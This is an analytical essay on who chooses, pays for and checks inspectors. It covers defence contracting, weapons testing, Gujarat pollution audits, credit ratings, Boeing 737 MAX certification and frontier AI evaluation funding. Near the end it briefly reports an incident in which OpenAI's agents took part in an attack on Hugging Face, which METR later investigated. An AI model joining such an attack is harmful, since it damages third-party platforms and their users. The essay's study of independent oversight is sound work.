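In the 1960s the Pentagon moved a large part of the defence budget away from cost-plus contracts within a few years, so the change might seem to avoid the selection problem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Incentive Contracting* (Fisher, 1968) reports that firm-fixed-price contracts rose from 31 per cent of defence contract spending in 1960 to 56 per cent in 1967. Overruns became smaller and less frequent, and the Pentagon took this as evidence that the new contracts made firms more efficient.

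Fisher, an economist at RAND, suspected, like Williamson, that firms were bargaining for higher targets, and he worked out how strong the temptation was. If the fee is a fraction p of the target cost T, and the contractor's share of any overrun or saving is s, its profit on an actual cost of C is

pT + s(T − C)

A contractor's profit rises by s if it cuts its actual cost by a dollar, but by p + s if it persuades the government to raise the target by a dollar. With a fee (p) of 7 per cent and a share (s) of 20 per cent, the firm earns 20 cents for each dollar it saves and 27 cents for each dollar of padding in the target.

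The padding need not have been dishonest, since a cautious firm would want a cushion against a loss it had not previously had to bear. Fisher noted, as did the two studies of 1966 and 1968, that contracts with stronger incentives had not produced larger savings. He thought it unlikely that incentive contracts had "had any real effect on costs or efficiency" under the purchasing practices of the time, although he could not observe what the same weapons would have cost under the old contracts.

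### Making sellers certify their costs

If a firm can profit by inflating the figures it brings to a negotiation, the buyer needs a way to check them. Congress provided one in 1962 with the Truth in Negotiations Act, after repeated revelations that contractors had overcharged the government. The act requires firms negotiating contracts above a certain value to disclose their cost and pricing data, such as labour costs and recent invoices, and to certify that the data are accurate, complete and current. The Pentagon can reduce the price if it later finds that a firm knowingly supplied bad data.

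The act works best against a supplier that knows its costs and has no competitors. It helps much less with a new weapon whose cost nobody knows, because a firm can certify what it paid for steel last year but not how many times it will have to redesign an engine. So the act was unlikely to prevent the overruns that Peck and Scherer measured, though it could stop a contractor from charging far too much for a gearbox it had already made many times.

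Congress has since narrowed the act. Toh and Gledhill report that the contract value above which it requires certified data rose from its original $100,000 to $2 million by 2025. They also describe an exemption for commercial products, which now covers military equipment "of a type" that the public might buy. Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the engine received commercial status. Boeing reported that 93 per cent of the military contracts it won in 2022 and early 2023 were too small to require certified data.

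Congress was still debating whether to go further when Toh and Gledhill wrote in October 2025. The final defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, went further in two ways.

The FY26 NDAA raised the threshold for mandatory cost certification from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts made after 30 June 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026), though the law firm Taft gives the old figure as $2 million. A sole supplier negotiating a $9 million order under the new threshold therefore no longer has an automatic duty to certify its costs. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* notes that the same part of the act also raised the approval limit for awards without competition from $10 million to $100 million.

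The act also exempted "nontraditional defense contractors" from certification, whatever the size of the contract. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that a company qualifies if it has had no contract in the past year that was subject to the full Cost Accounting Standards, the government's accounting rules for large contractors. The test does not depend on the company's size, and Toh and Gledhill thought that Microsoft might qualify. Many AI developers probably would too. The exemption also covers the standard rules on which costs the government will repay, and an ordinary cost-plus contract depends on those rules.

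These changes require fewer firms to certify their data, which works against the presidential order of April 2026 that made fixed prices the default. Certified data are most useful for fixed-price contracts. The government relies more on an honest opening figure in those contracts because it has to get the price right before it signs, whereas under cost-plus it sees the firm's costs as the bills arrive.

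### Who paid for the failures

Individual programmes cannot settle what caused overruns in general, but they do show what happened to the bill under each kind of contract.

The C-5A, a giant Air Force transport aircraft, was the best-known product of McNamara's fixed-price Total Package Procurement. Lockheed won the contract in 1965, and its costs soon exceeded the price by so much that the company's survival was in doubt. In 1971 the government converted the contract to cost reimbursement. Lockheed accepted a fixed loss of about $200 million, and taxpayers paid for the rest of the overrun. The Air Force received 81 aircraft instead of the roughly 120 it had planned.

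The government refused to rescue the contractors on the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing it under a fixed-price incentive contract, and by 1990 it was very late and well over its price. Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled it in January 1991, before any A-12 had flown. The government had paid about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft, and the firms had spent more than they were paid. The dispute over the money stayed in court until 2014, when the contractors agreed to provide about $400 million in goods and services to settle it.

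Boeing's KC-46, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight, comes closest to what supporters of fixed prices hope for. Boeing lost about $7 billion on it, according to *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design* (Miller and Clift, 2025). Boeing's shareholders bore costs that taxpayers would have borne under a cost-plus contract. The Air Force still had to wait for the tanker. It declared the KC-46 ready for initial use in October 2024, but GAO reports that the programme has not yet delivered everything this status requires.

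The KC-46 contract may also hurt the government in later competitions. Boeing has said that it will no longer bid for fixed-price development work, and Miller and Clift list other large contractors that have turned down such work or threatened to. Besser (2025), in *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, argues that this will leave the government with fewer bidders and less bargaining power, and that it should keep cost-plus for early development. Contractors have an interest in making this threat, and it would be more convincing if they had kept to it for a decade. Still, only a few firms can build a tanker or a bomber, so the government cannot easily ignore the threat.

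The Sentinel, a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing under a cost-plus contract, fits the common account better than the other programmes. Northrop was the only bidder. Bertuca (2025) reports in *GAO tallies nearly $50B in Pentagon weapons cost growth, increased delays* that the programme accounted for 73 per cent of a year's cost growth across the Pentagon's major weapons, or about $36 billion. Taxpayers will bear almost all of that increase. When the estimated cost reached about $141 billion in 2024, 81 per cent above the original, the Pentagon reviewed the programme and decided to continue because it saw no acceptable alternative.

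Even here, the contract explains only part of the cost increase. Most of the increase that the Pentagon reported in 2024 was in the expected cost of the launch sites and of converting them from the old missile. Much of that work lay years ahead and outside the development contract, so a fixed price for development would not have made the silos cheaper to rebuild.

A buyer can also waste most of its money under a fixed-price contract, even without an overrun, if the product is useless. The Army bought its augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft under firm-fixed-price production contracts. GAO found that soldiers considered them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment, and almost 10,000 are now in storage. *Beyond Business as Usual*, a report that GAO prepared for Congress in June 2026, argues that waste in weapons buying mainly takes this form, with billions of dollars and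 decades of work producing nothing usable.

### How much the contract explains

The 1960s comparisons show roughly how much the type of contract affected costs once work had begun. The gap between contract types was about 5 or 6 per cent of cost, or 2 to 4 per cent after allowing for higher fees, and incentives may not explain all of it. The weapons Peck and Scherer studied cost 220 per cent more than estimated. That overrun is measured from an early promise and the gap between contract types from a negotiated target, but the overrun is so much larger that the different baselines matter little.

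Cost-plus contracts may have done more harm before the work began. Firms could safely bid low under them, so some of the cost growth that Peck and Scherer measured may reflect low estimates that firms would not have risked at a fixed price. Cost growth was smaller in percentage terms in the 1970s and 1980s, which is consistent with this explanation because the Pentagon was using much less cost-plus by then. But better estimating and less ambitious designs could also explain the smaller percentages, and nobody ran an experiment to separate these explanations.

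Technical uncertainty explains a good deal more of the overruns. Marshall and Meckling found that costs and delays grew more when a weapon required a larger technological advance. Peck and Scherer agreed that uncertainty was a likely cause of overruns, but not that it was the only one. If the estimates had been unbiased, some programmes would have cost far less than estimated. Nearly all the programmes in Peck and Scherer's sample cost more than twice their estimates, so something else, such as optimism or the competition to win the contract, must have made the estimates too low.

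Lock-in helps to explain why the government kept paying. Lichtenberg found that when a weapon's estimated cost rose by 10 per cent because of delays, the Pentagon cut its planned order by about 12 per cent. When the rise came from correcting an error in the earlier estimate, it cut the order by only about 3 per cent, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the response to delays may reflect officials both postponing and cutting weapons they no longer wanted, but the result stayed about the same when Lichtenberg tried to correct for this.

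The government had more leverage when it could credibly threaten to buy elsewhere. Dominy and colleagues say that the threat of buying an existing aircraft put pressure on the maker of the C-17 transport. They contrast this with satellites, where a single contract usually covers both development and production, and bidders tended to promise radical innovations and schedules they could not achieve. The satellite contracts were mostly cost-plus, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of lock-in. But Dominy and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the government having no later orders to withhold. Such leverage may also have become rarer. Wang and San Miguel report that single-source contracts rose from 76 per cent of spending on major programmes in 2004 to 87 per cent in 2008.

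The evidence does not show exactly how much each of the three causes contributed to the overruns, but the type of contract looks like the smallest. It had a much larger effect on who paid. Under cost-plus contracts, the taxpayer paid nearly the whole bill, while under fixed-price contracts the contractor paid it for as long as the government was willing to let the contractor take the loss.

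## What happens when the inspected party runs or pays for its own inspection?

Buying a certificate for an AI system is more like buying a weapons test than buying a weapon. A government orders a test to learn how well a weapon works, so a test that no weapon could fail is worthless. The main danger in buying tests is therefore a false pass, a favourable result for a product that should have failed.

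How likely a false pass is, and how much it matters, depends on who chooses the inspector, who pays, who checks the inspector's work and who suffers if the inspector is wrong. Critics of "inspected-party-pays" arrangements usually have in mind a firm that both chooses and pays its inspector. But one party can choose the inspector while another pays, as has happened in American weapons testing for four decades.

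### The gun and the armoured vehicle

In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Pentagon. Operational testing means having ordinary troops use a weapon in realistic conditions. Until then, the people who supervised these tests belonged to the same organisations that were trying to buy the weapons. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) explains that Congress acted on reports that this conflict of interest had led to inadequate tests and new weapons that performed poorly.

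The Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, shows what could go wrong when a contractor helps test its own product. The Army planned to buy 614 of the guns for about $4 billion. To get them quickly, it scheduled less testing than usual before production and left the contractor, Ford Aerospace, largely alone. The Army had planned to have its independent test agencies check the gun's reliability, but dropped the plan when the contractor delivered an unacceptable prototype. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) reported that the contractor and the Army's project manager were jointly running some reliability tests instead. The Army planned no independent reliability tests until production had begun.

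The gun did not face a realistic battlefield test until 1985. By then it had met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that testers checked under controlled conditions, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), but some of the failures were serious, including one in detecting targets. The Army concluded from the field tests that the gun was significantly better than the weapon it was to replace. The director of the new test office concluded that it was only marginally better than other available weapons, ineffective at air defence and too often out of service to be fit for combat. The Secretary of Defense accepted the director's view and cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns.

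This fixed-price purchase went well by the standards of the previous section, since costs to the government stayed fairly stable until the end. But the contract gave the Army options to order three yearly batches at prices agreed in advance, by set dates and regardless of how the gun performed. GAO found that these favourable prices pushed officials to go ahead despite the technical problems. The Army took up the first two options, for 146 guns at target prices of about $789 million, before it had any realistic test results. The warranty did not help much because it covered the specifications and not performance in the field.

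A letter from several members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lists the Sergeant York among the scandals that led to the new office, along with the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The dates fit only loosely, because the gun's troubles were known by 1983 but its decisive tests came two years after the law that created the office. The episode is better evidence of what the office could do once it existed than of why it was created.

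The Bradley, an armoured infantry carrier, raised a different problem: a tester can get a favourable result by choosing what to test. The Army fired weapons at Bradleys to see how well they protected the people inside. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) concluded that the first phase gave no realistic picture of the vehicle's vulnerability or of likely casualties. The Army had collected too little information, and its report left out expected casualties. An official who monitored the tests said that the testers had aimed away from the vehicle's critical areas, which, if true, could have made the overall results misleading even if every measurement was accurate.

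The Bradley dispute came after the 1983 law that created the test office, so that law had not settled the matter. The National Academies' *Board on Army Science and Technology Review of the Army's Assessment Methodology* describes a three-way disagreement in 1986 among the Army, the Defense Secretary's office and Congress over how to fire at combat-loaded Bradleys and what the results meant. Congress responded by requiring live-fire tests of weapons in development before they could go beyond low-rate production, as GAO reported in 1987.

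### An inspector the programme pays for but cannot choose

Under current law, a major weapon cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed an operational test and the director has reported on it to Congress. The armed services still run the tests, but the director must first approve their plans in writing. The U.S. Code's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* requires that Congress receive the director's report exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it, though the Secretary may add comments. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test unless they would also operate or maintain the weapon in combat. A firm that helped develop the weapon may not set the criteria for judging it.

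The same law takes the cost of the tests out of the weapon's own budget. The programme under inspection therefore pays for its inspection, but it cannot hire a different director or hold back the money if it expects a bad report. (The money is also public, which makes this a gentler case than a company paying from its own profits.)

GAO's 1988 report *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* found that tests under the office's supervision still tended to make weapons look better than they would probably be in combat. GAO's 1997 study of 13 weapons was more favourable. It found that the office had obtained more testing for eight of them and, for five, had reached a different conclusion from the armed service buying the weapon.

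One of the 13 was a new version of the Apache helicopter. The office insisted that the Army run the old version through the same exercises for comparison. The extra testing favoured the new helicopter, which was about eight times more survivable and never fired on its own side, while the old one did so 34 times. With the C-17 transport, the office forced tests of mass parachute drops from aircraft flying close together, and these confirmed limitations serious enough that the Army had still not approved such drops.

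Programme managers complained that much of this testing was unnecessary. They had an interest in saying so, but the office is biased too, since it doesn't bear the cost of tests or delays and so has little reason to stop asking for more tests. GAO sided with the office on the cases it studied, because the additional tests had reduced uncertainty before the decision to start full production. It also noted that the director can report that a weapon does not work but cannot stop the Pentagon from buying it.

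### The cuts of 2025

An inspector can keep its legal powers but lose the staff it needs to use them. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons.

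Accounts of the cut differ because their figures measure different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff beforehand, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO's later audit counted 126 civilian posts, 106 of them occupied. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half its civilians. It also reduced the number of weapons it oversees from 265 to 173.

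GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that even the shorter list was too much for the remaining staff. They told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They also had trouble accessing test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the data and the Pentagon had stopped work on its contract. GAO has since asked whether the Pentagon should have its own data repository.

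These findings are about capacity and risk. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught, though such a fault might take years to appear. Former officials interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought the cuts could speed up weapons delivery, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

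The office's coverage was already patchy. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route for buying weapons quickly, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of its staff feared that the armed services would choose this route to avoid the tests that the law requires elsewhere. Even a programme that cannot choose its inspector may therefore be able to avoid inspection by choosing a different route.

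By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also taken all the office's unclassified annual reports off its website, according to the letter that Senator Warren's office published. Congress has told the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. But the Secretary still decides how much to request, and he is also responsible for the programmes the office criticises.

### Did industry's own tests replace the government's?

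The bill that Toh and Gledhill criticised in 2025 would have created an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" that relied substantially on companies to test their own products. Congress enacted a pathway of that name as section 218 of the defence act signed in December 2025. The enacted version allows the use of companies' results but leaves the armed services in charge of testing.

Each service writes a single strategy for both developmental testing, which looks for design faults, and operational testing. The data can include the contractor's own test results. The service must have a process for validating those results independently, "if needed". The law does not define when validation is needed, so the strength of this check depends heavily on who decides. The government owns all the raw data, and the director of the test office has unrestricted access to data for the programmes the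 office oversees.

In return, programmes on the pathway are exempt from the initial operational test that other major weapons must pass before full production. The director may criticise a test strategy but may not demand a particular test or insist on approving the plan in advance. The office got its comparison for the Apache by insisting on it. On the new pathway, it could point out at any stage that a comparison was missing but could not require the armed service to make one.

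The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* presented the pathway in July 2025 as a measure for software programmes, but the final law covers new programmes relating to software and to certain hardware, plus any other programme the Secretary designates. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which a committee approved in June 2026, would limit automatic coverage to programmes that use the Pentagon's special route for buying software.

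The Pentagon has reasonable grounds for changing how it tests. GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a design develops. A single large test near the end of development suits a gun better than software that changes every month. Toh and Gledhill worried specifically about merging developmental and operational testing. Failure in developmental testing is a normal part of engineering, but failure in operational testing is a reason not to buy. If a programme never separates the two, the people running it can describe every failure as a step in development.

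### A headset with no pass mark

Independent testers also need to know what would count as failing. Officials had not set a minimum level of user acceptance for the Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), so no amount of complaint from soldiers amounted to a failed test.

The Pentagon's inspector general warned in 2022 that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment soldiers would not want to use. A member of Congress later disclosed that most soldiers in a trial had reported at least one physical impairment. By October 2025, seven years and $1.5 billion after the original award, the Army had still not settled on an effective prototype. It was moving the contract from Microsoft to the defence company Anduril, and Toh and Gledhill note that the Army had not disclosed any change to its testing standards.

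The Sergeant York met most of its 163 specifications but was not much use against aircraft, while the headset had no standard for the thing that mattered most. AI certification could fail in either way. A developer could satisfy a long list of written requirements that have little to do with danger, or could pass because nobody had decided beforehand what result would be unacceptable.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

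The best evidence on how an inspector's incentives affect the results comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there with high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant ordinarily chooses and pays its auditor, who measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator can fine the plant or close it.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random. Each auditor received, from a central pool, a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent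 technical staff then repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59 per cent, and a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

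The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them. A related experiment by the same four economists, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), supports this reading. It roughly doubled government inspections at randomly chosen plants but had little effect on average emissions, because the additional visits mostly found violations too small for the regulator to punish.

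The audit experiment cannot show which part of the reform worked, because plants lost the ability to choose their auditors, pay them directly and bargain over the fee at the same time as the re-checks began.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let V be the future work that an auditor would lose by failing a client, and k the money saved by inventing a reading instead of taking one. Let c be the chance of being caught and D the loss if that happens. A false pass is profitable when

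V + k > cD

Suppose that V is 30, k is 5, D is 100 and c is 2 per cent. The auditor gains 35 from a false pass and risks an expected loss of 2. Random assignment alone reduces V to zero, but the remaining gain of 5 still exceeds 2, so the auditor cheats. Re-checks alone raise c to 20 per cent and the expected loss to 20, but the gain is still 35, so the auditor cheats. The auditor is honest only when both are in place, because the gain is then 5 and the expected loss is 20. If V were 10, re-checks alone would be enough, because the gain would be 15 against an expected loss of 20. These figures are invented, and we cannot tell from the experiment which value of V is closer to the truth in Gujarat.

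The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that inspectors become honest once the inspected firm stops paying them. Central payment might have had little effect without the re-checks. The result might also have been much the same if the plants had kept paying, at a fixed rate, auditors they had not chosen. To find out, the researchers would have needed a separate group of plants for each change, and many more plants overall.

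The re-checks also depended on an accepted method of measurement, which AI evaluators mostly lack. A technician can return to a chimney, take the same reading and see whether the auditor's figure was plausible. If someone repeats an evaluation of an AI model and gets a different answer, the first evaluator may have been dishonest, or the second may just have tested the model in a different way.

### Credit ratings before 2008

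A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for the main American agencies' ratings by subscribing to their publications. The agencies then began to charge the issuers, the companies and banks whose bonds they rated. Decades later, they gave their highest rating, AAA, to huge numbers of securities backed by American mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

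There is good evidence that agencies give bonds higher ratings when issuers pay. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two largest agencies, which began charging corporate issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Between those years, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose most for weaker borrowers and for bonds on which S&P could expect higher fees. The payment systems were not assigned at random, but because both agencies were rating the same bonds at the same time, it is hard to attribute the change to the economy.

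*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, by John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012), found signs of leniency nearer to the crash. The study covered 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds divided into safer and riskier slices. A leading rating agency had often made the AAA slice larger than its own model justified, and the bundles with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

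Payment cannot be the whole explanation, though. Issuers had been paying for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds for more than 30 years, and those ratings held up far better in the crisis. Lawrence White (2010), in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies*, points to a difference in customers. Thousands of companies issued ordinary bonds, so an agency could offend any one of them without losing much business. A handful of banks put together most of the mortgage securities, and each could take many profitable deals to a rival agency. The securities were also much harder to understand, so outsiders were less likely to notice a generous rating.

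Letting issuers choose which rating to publish can distort ratings even if every agency is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) model agencies that make honest mistakes, rating some securities too high and others too low. An issuer asks several agencies for a rating and publishes the most favourable. This does little harm when the security is simple, because the ratings are close together. When it is complex, they are far apart and the published one is far too high. The same winner's curse occurs in weapons bidding, where the buyer selects the lowest cost estimate.

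Some of the error was probably sincere. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, 2012) observes that the banks which understood these securities best kept large amounts of them and lost fortunes. This makes more sense if the banks shared the agencies' belief that house prices would not fall sharply nationwide than if they knew the ratings were false.

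Having investors pay for ratings might not have helped either. Charles Calomiris, an economist at Columbia University, has argued that many fund managers wanted generous ratings because the rules let them hold only highly rated securities, and they sought the best return within those rules. The money at risk belonged to their clients. Issuer payment may also have had a benefit. In *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties*, Samuel Bonsall (2014) studied the same switches of the 1970s and found that ratings became better predictors of how companies would fare, which he linked to paying issuers giving the agencies better information. A body that inspects frontier AI models would face a similar trade-off, since it could see little without the developer's cooperation.

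Before the 2008 crash, hardly anyone checked the credit rating agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission gained formal powers over them only in 2006, and the same law barred it from regulating how the agencies determined their ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign an agency to each new structured security. The final legislation replaced this with a study, and issuers still pay the agencies that rate their securities.

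### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. In the older version of this system, the FAA appointed those employees and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing ran its own unit under a broader authorisation. Boeing selected, paid and managed the unit's members, while the FAA supervised the unit as a whole.

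The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on the reading of a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software activated unexpectedly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session and did not report it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 per cent of those who replied said they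 had experienced potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had made it considerably more powerful during development, and the documents that reached the regulator did not properly reflect the change. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have looked harder at the design if they had known.

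Delegation was only one reason the FAA was poorly informed about the Boeing 737 MAX. When Boeing settled a criminal charge in 2021, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. That group was made up of government staff, so a regulator with no delegates could have been misled in the same way. A jury later acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged. The House committee also described cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, so public employment had not made those managers independent.

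In December 2020, Congress changed the arrangement with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve each member of a manufacturer's inspection unit and protects the members' right to speak directly to the agency. Managers who pressure them can face civil penalties. The FAA must also review certain critical design features itself before it can delegate them, but the manufacturer still pays the unit's members.

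The results are mixed. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which made interference harder but still left room for retaliation through decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold it in place. That was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about the new rules for approving designs.

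The FAA took over the final safety sign-off of every new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it began sharing the task with Boeing again, and Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors now issue certificates in alternate weeks. If the two groups pass aircraft at different rates, the FAA will have a rough check on Boeing's delegates that it never had before. The agency's stated purpose, however, was to free its inspectors for other work in the factory.

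### Choosing, paying and checking

The cases look less alike when their arrangements are set side by side.

| Case | Who chose the inspector | Who paid | Who checked the inspector | Who suffered from a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major weapons under the 1983 law | The law and the President, who appoints the director | The weapon's own budget for tests; the Pentagon for the office | Congress, through reports and GAO audits | Troops and taxpayers |
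| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely | People living nearby |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random assignment | A central pool | Technical staff who repeated the readings | People living nearby |
| Mortgage ratings before 2008 | The issuing bank | The issuing bank | Almost nobody | Investors, then the wider public |
| 737 MAX certification | Boeing | Boeing, through salaries | The FAA, with incomplete information | Passengers and crews, then Boeing |

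In the three arrangements that failed, the inspected party chose the inspector and the checking was weak. Because both were present each time, the comparison cannot separate their effects, and neither could the Gujarat experiment. It does give some reason to doubt that payment alone is decisive, since weapons programmes have paid for their operational tests for decades and directors have continued to report that weapons do not work. The 2025 cuts suggest that the inspecting body's budget deserves more attention than the bill for any single test, because the Pentagon could not choose a more lenient inspector but could leave the existing one understaffed.

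Fear of the consequences did not prevent false passes either. Boeing lost more than $20 billion over the MAX, and several of the banks that had arranged the mortgage securities collapsed or needed rescuing. In hindsight, both had good reason to want a stricter inspector. At the time, though, a stricter inspector would have delayed an aircraft or lost them a deal, and the people making the decision thought a disaster was unlikely. A frontier developer would also suffer badly if a model it had certified caused a catastrophe, but Boeing had the same motive to be careful.

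## Who pays for frontier AI evaluation now, and who would under the new rules?

At the end of 2026, frontier developers do most of the testing of their own models, with their own staff and money. Outsiders also test some models, usually at the developer's invitation, with funding from charities, taxpayers or the developer. No American law in force yet requires a developer to hire an outside inspector. New rules would require this, but under nearly all of them the developer would still choose and pay the inspector.

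### What 75 system cards disclose

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the model and reports some of the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations internally. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

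The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' model cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. An evaluator that falls out with one developer or funder therefore has few others to turn to. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008 were in a similar position, because a handful of banks brought them most of that business.

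The 68 per cent figure is a share of the evaluations that developers chose to cite, and they can leave out tests they would rather not discuss. Government tests of classified matters may also be missing. Each evaluation counts once, whether it was an afternoon's run of a standard benchmark or months of red-teaming, so the figure doesn't measure the share of effort or spending. The true internal share could be higher, because developers probably run many small tests that never appear in a card, or lower, if they leave out some outside work.

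### Getting in by invitation

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 survey of the field, identifies only a few specialised private evaluators. It names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and notes that each often concentrates on particular risks. Developers take part voluntarily, and few do.

OpenAI's safety framework lets the company decide when to involve outside evaluators. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promised to work with them if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The review gave the framework 25 per cent for having third parties repeat its evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the safeguards there are good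 enough.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the present market as self-regulation, in which frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluations. If companies can shop around, an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. This inference from other industries is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested it on AI evaluators as Duflo and her colleagues tested it on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

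### An inquiry that ran on its subject's credits

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has tried to avoid the problem. It has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it accepts free access and computing credits. It relies mainly on donations.

In 2026 METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). METR used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

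The credits differed from a $400,000 fee because METR could not pay salaries with them and they probably cost OpenAI much less than their list price. But if OpenAI had refused to provide them, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere, and $400,000 is a lot for a charity to spend on a single inquiry. In the previous section's model of a dishonest auditor, V stood for the future work that an auditor would lose by failing a client. For an evaluator that takes no fees, V is the access and credits it would lose, so refusing payment reduces V but not to zero.

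Using one of OpenAI's models to investigate another also raises a technical concern. If both models miss the same problem, the investigators may miss it too. Using a rival's model would have avoided this, but it would have meant sending details of the incident to a competitor.

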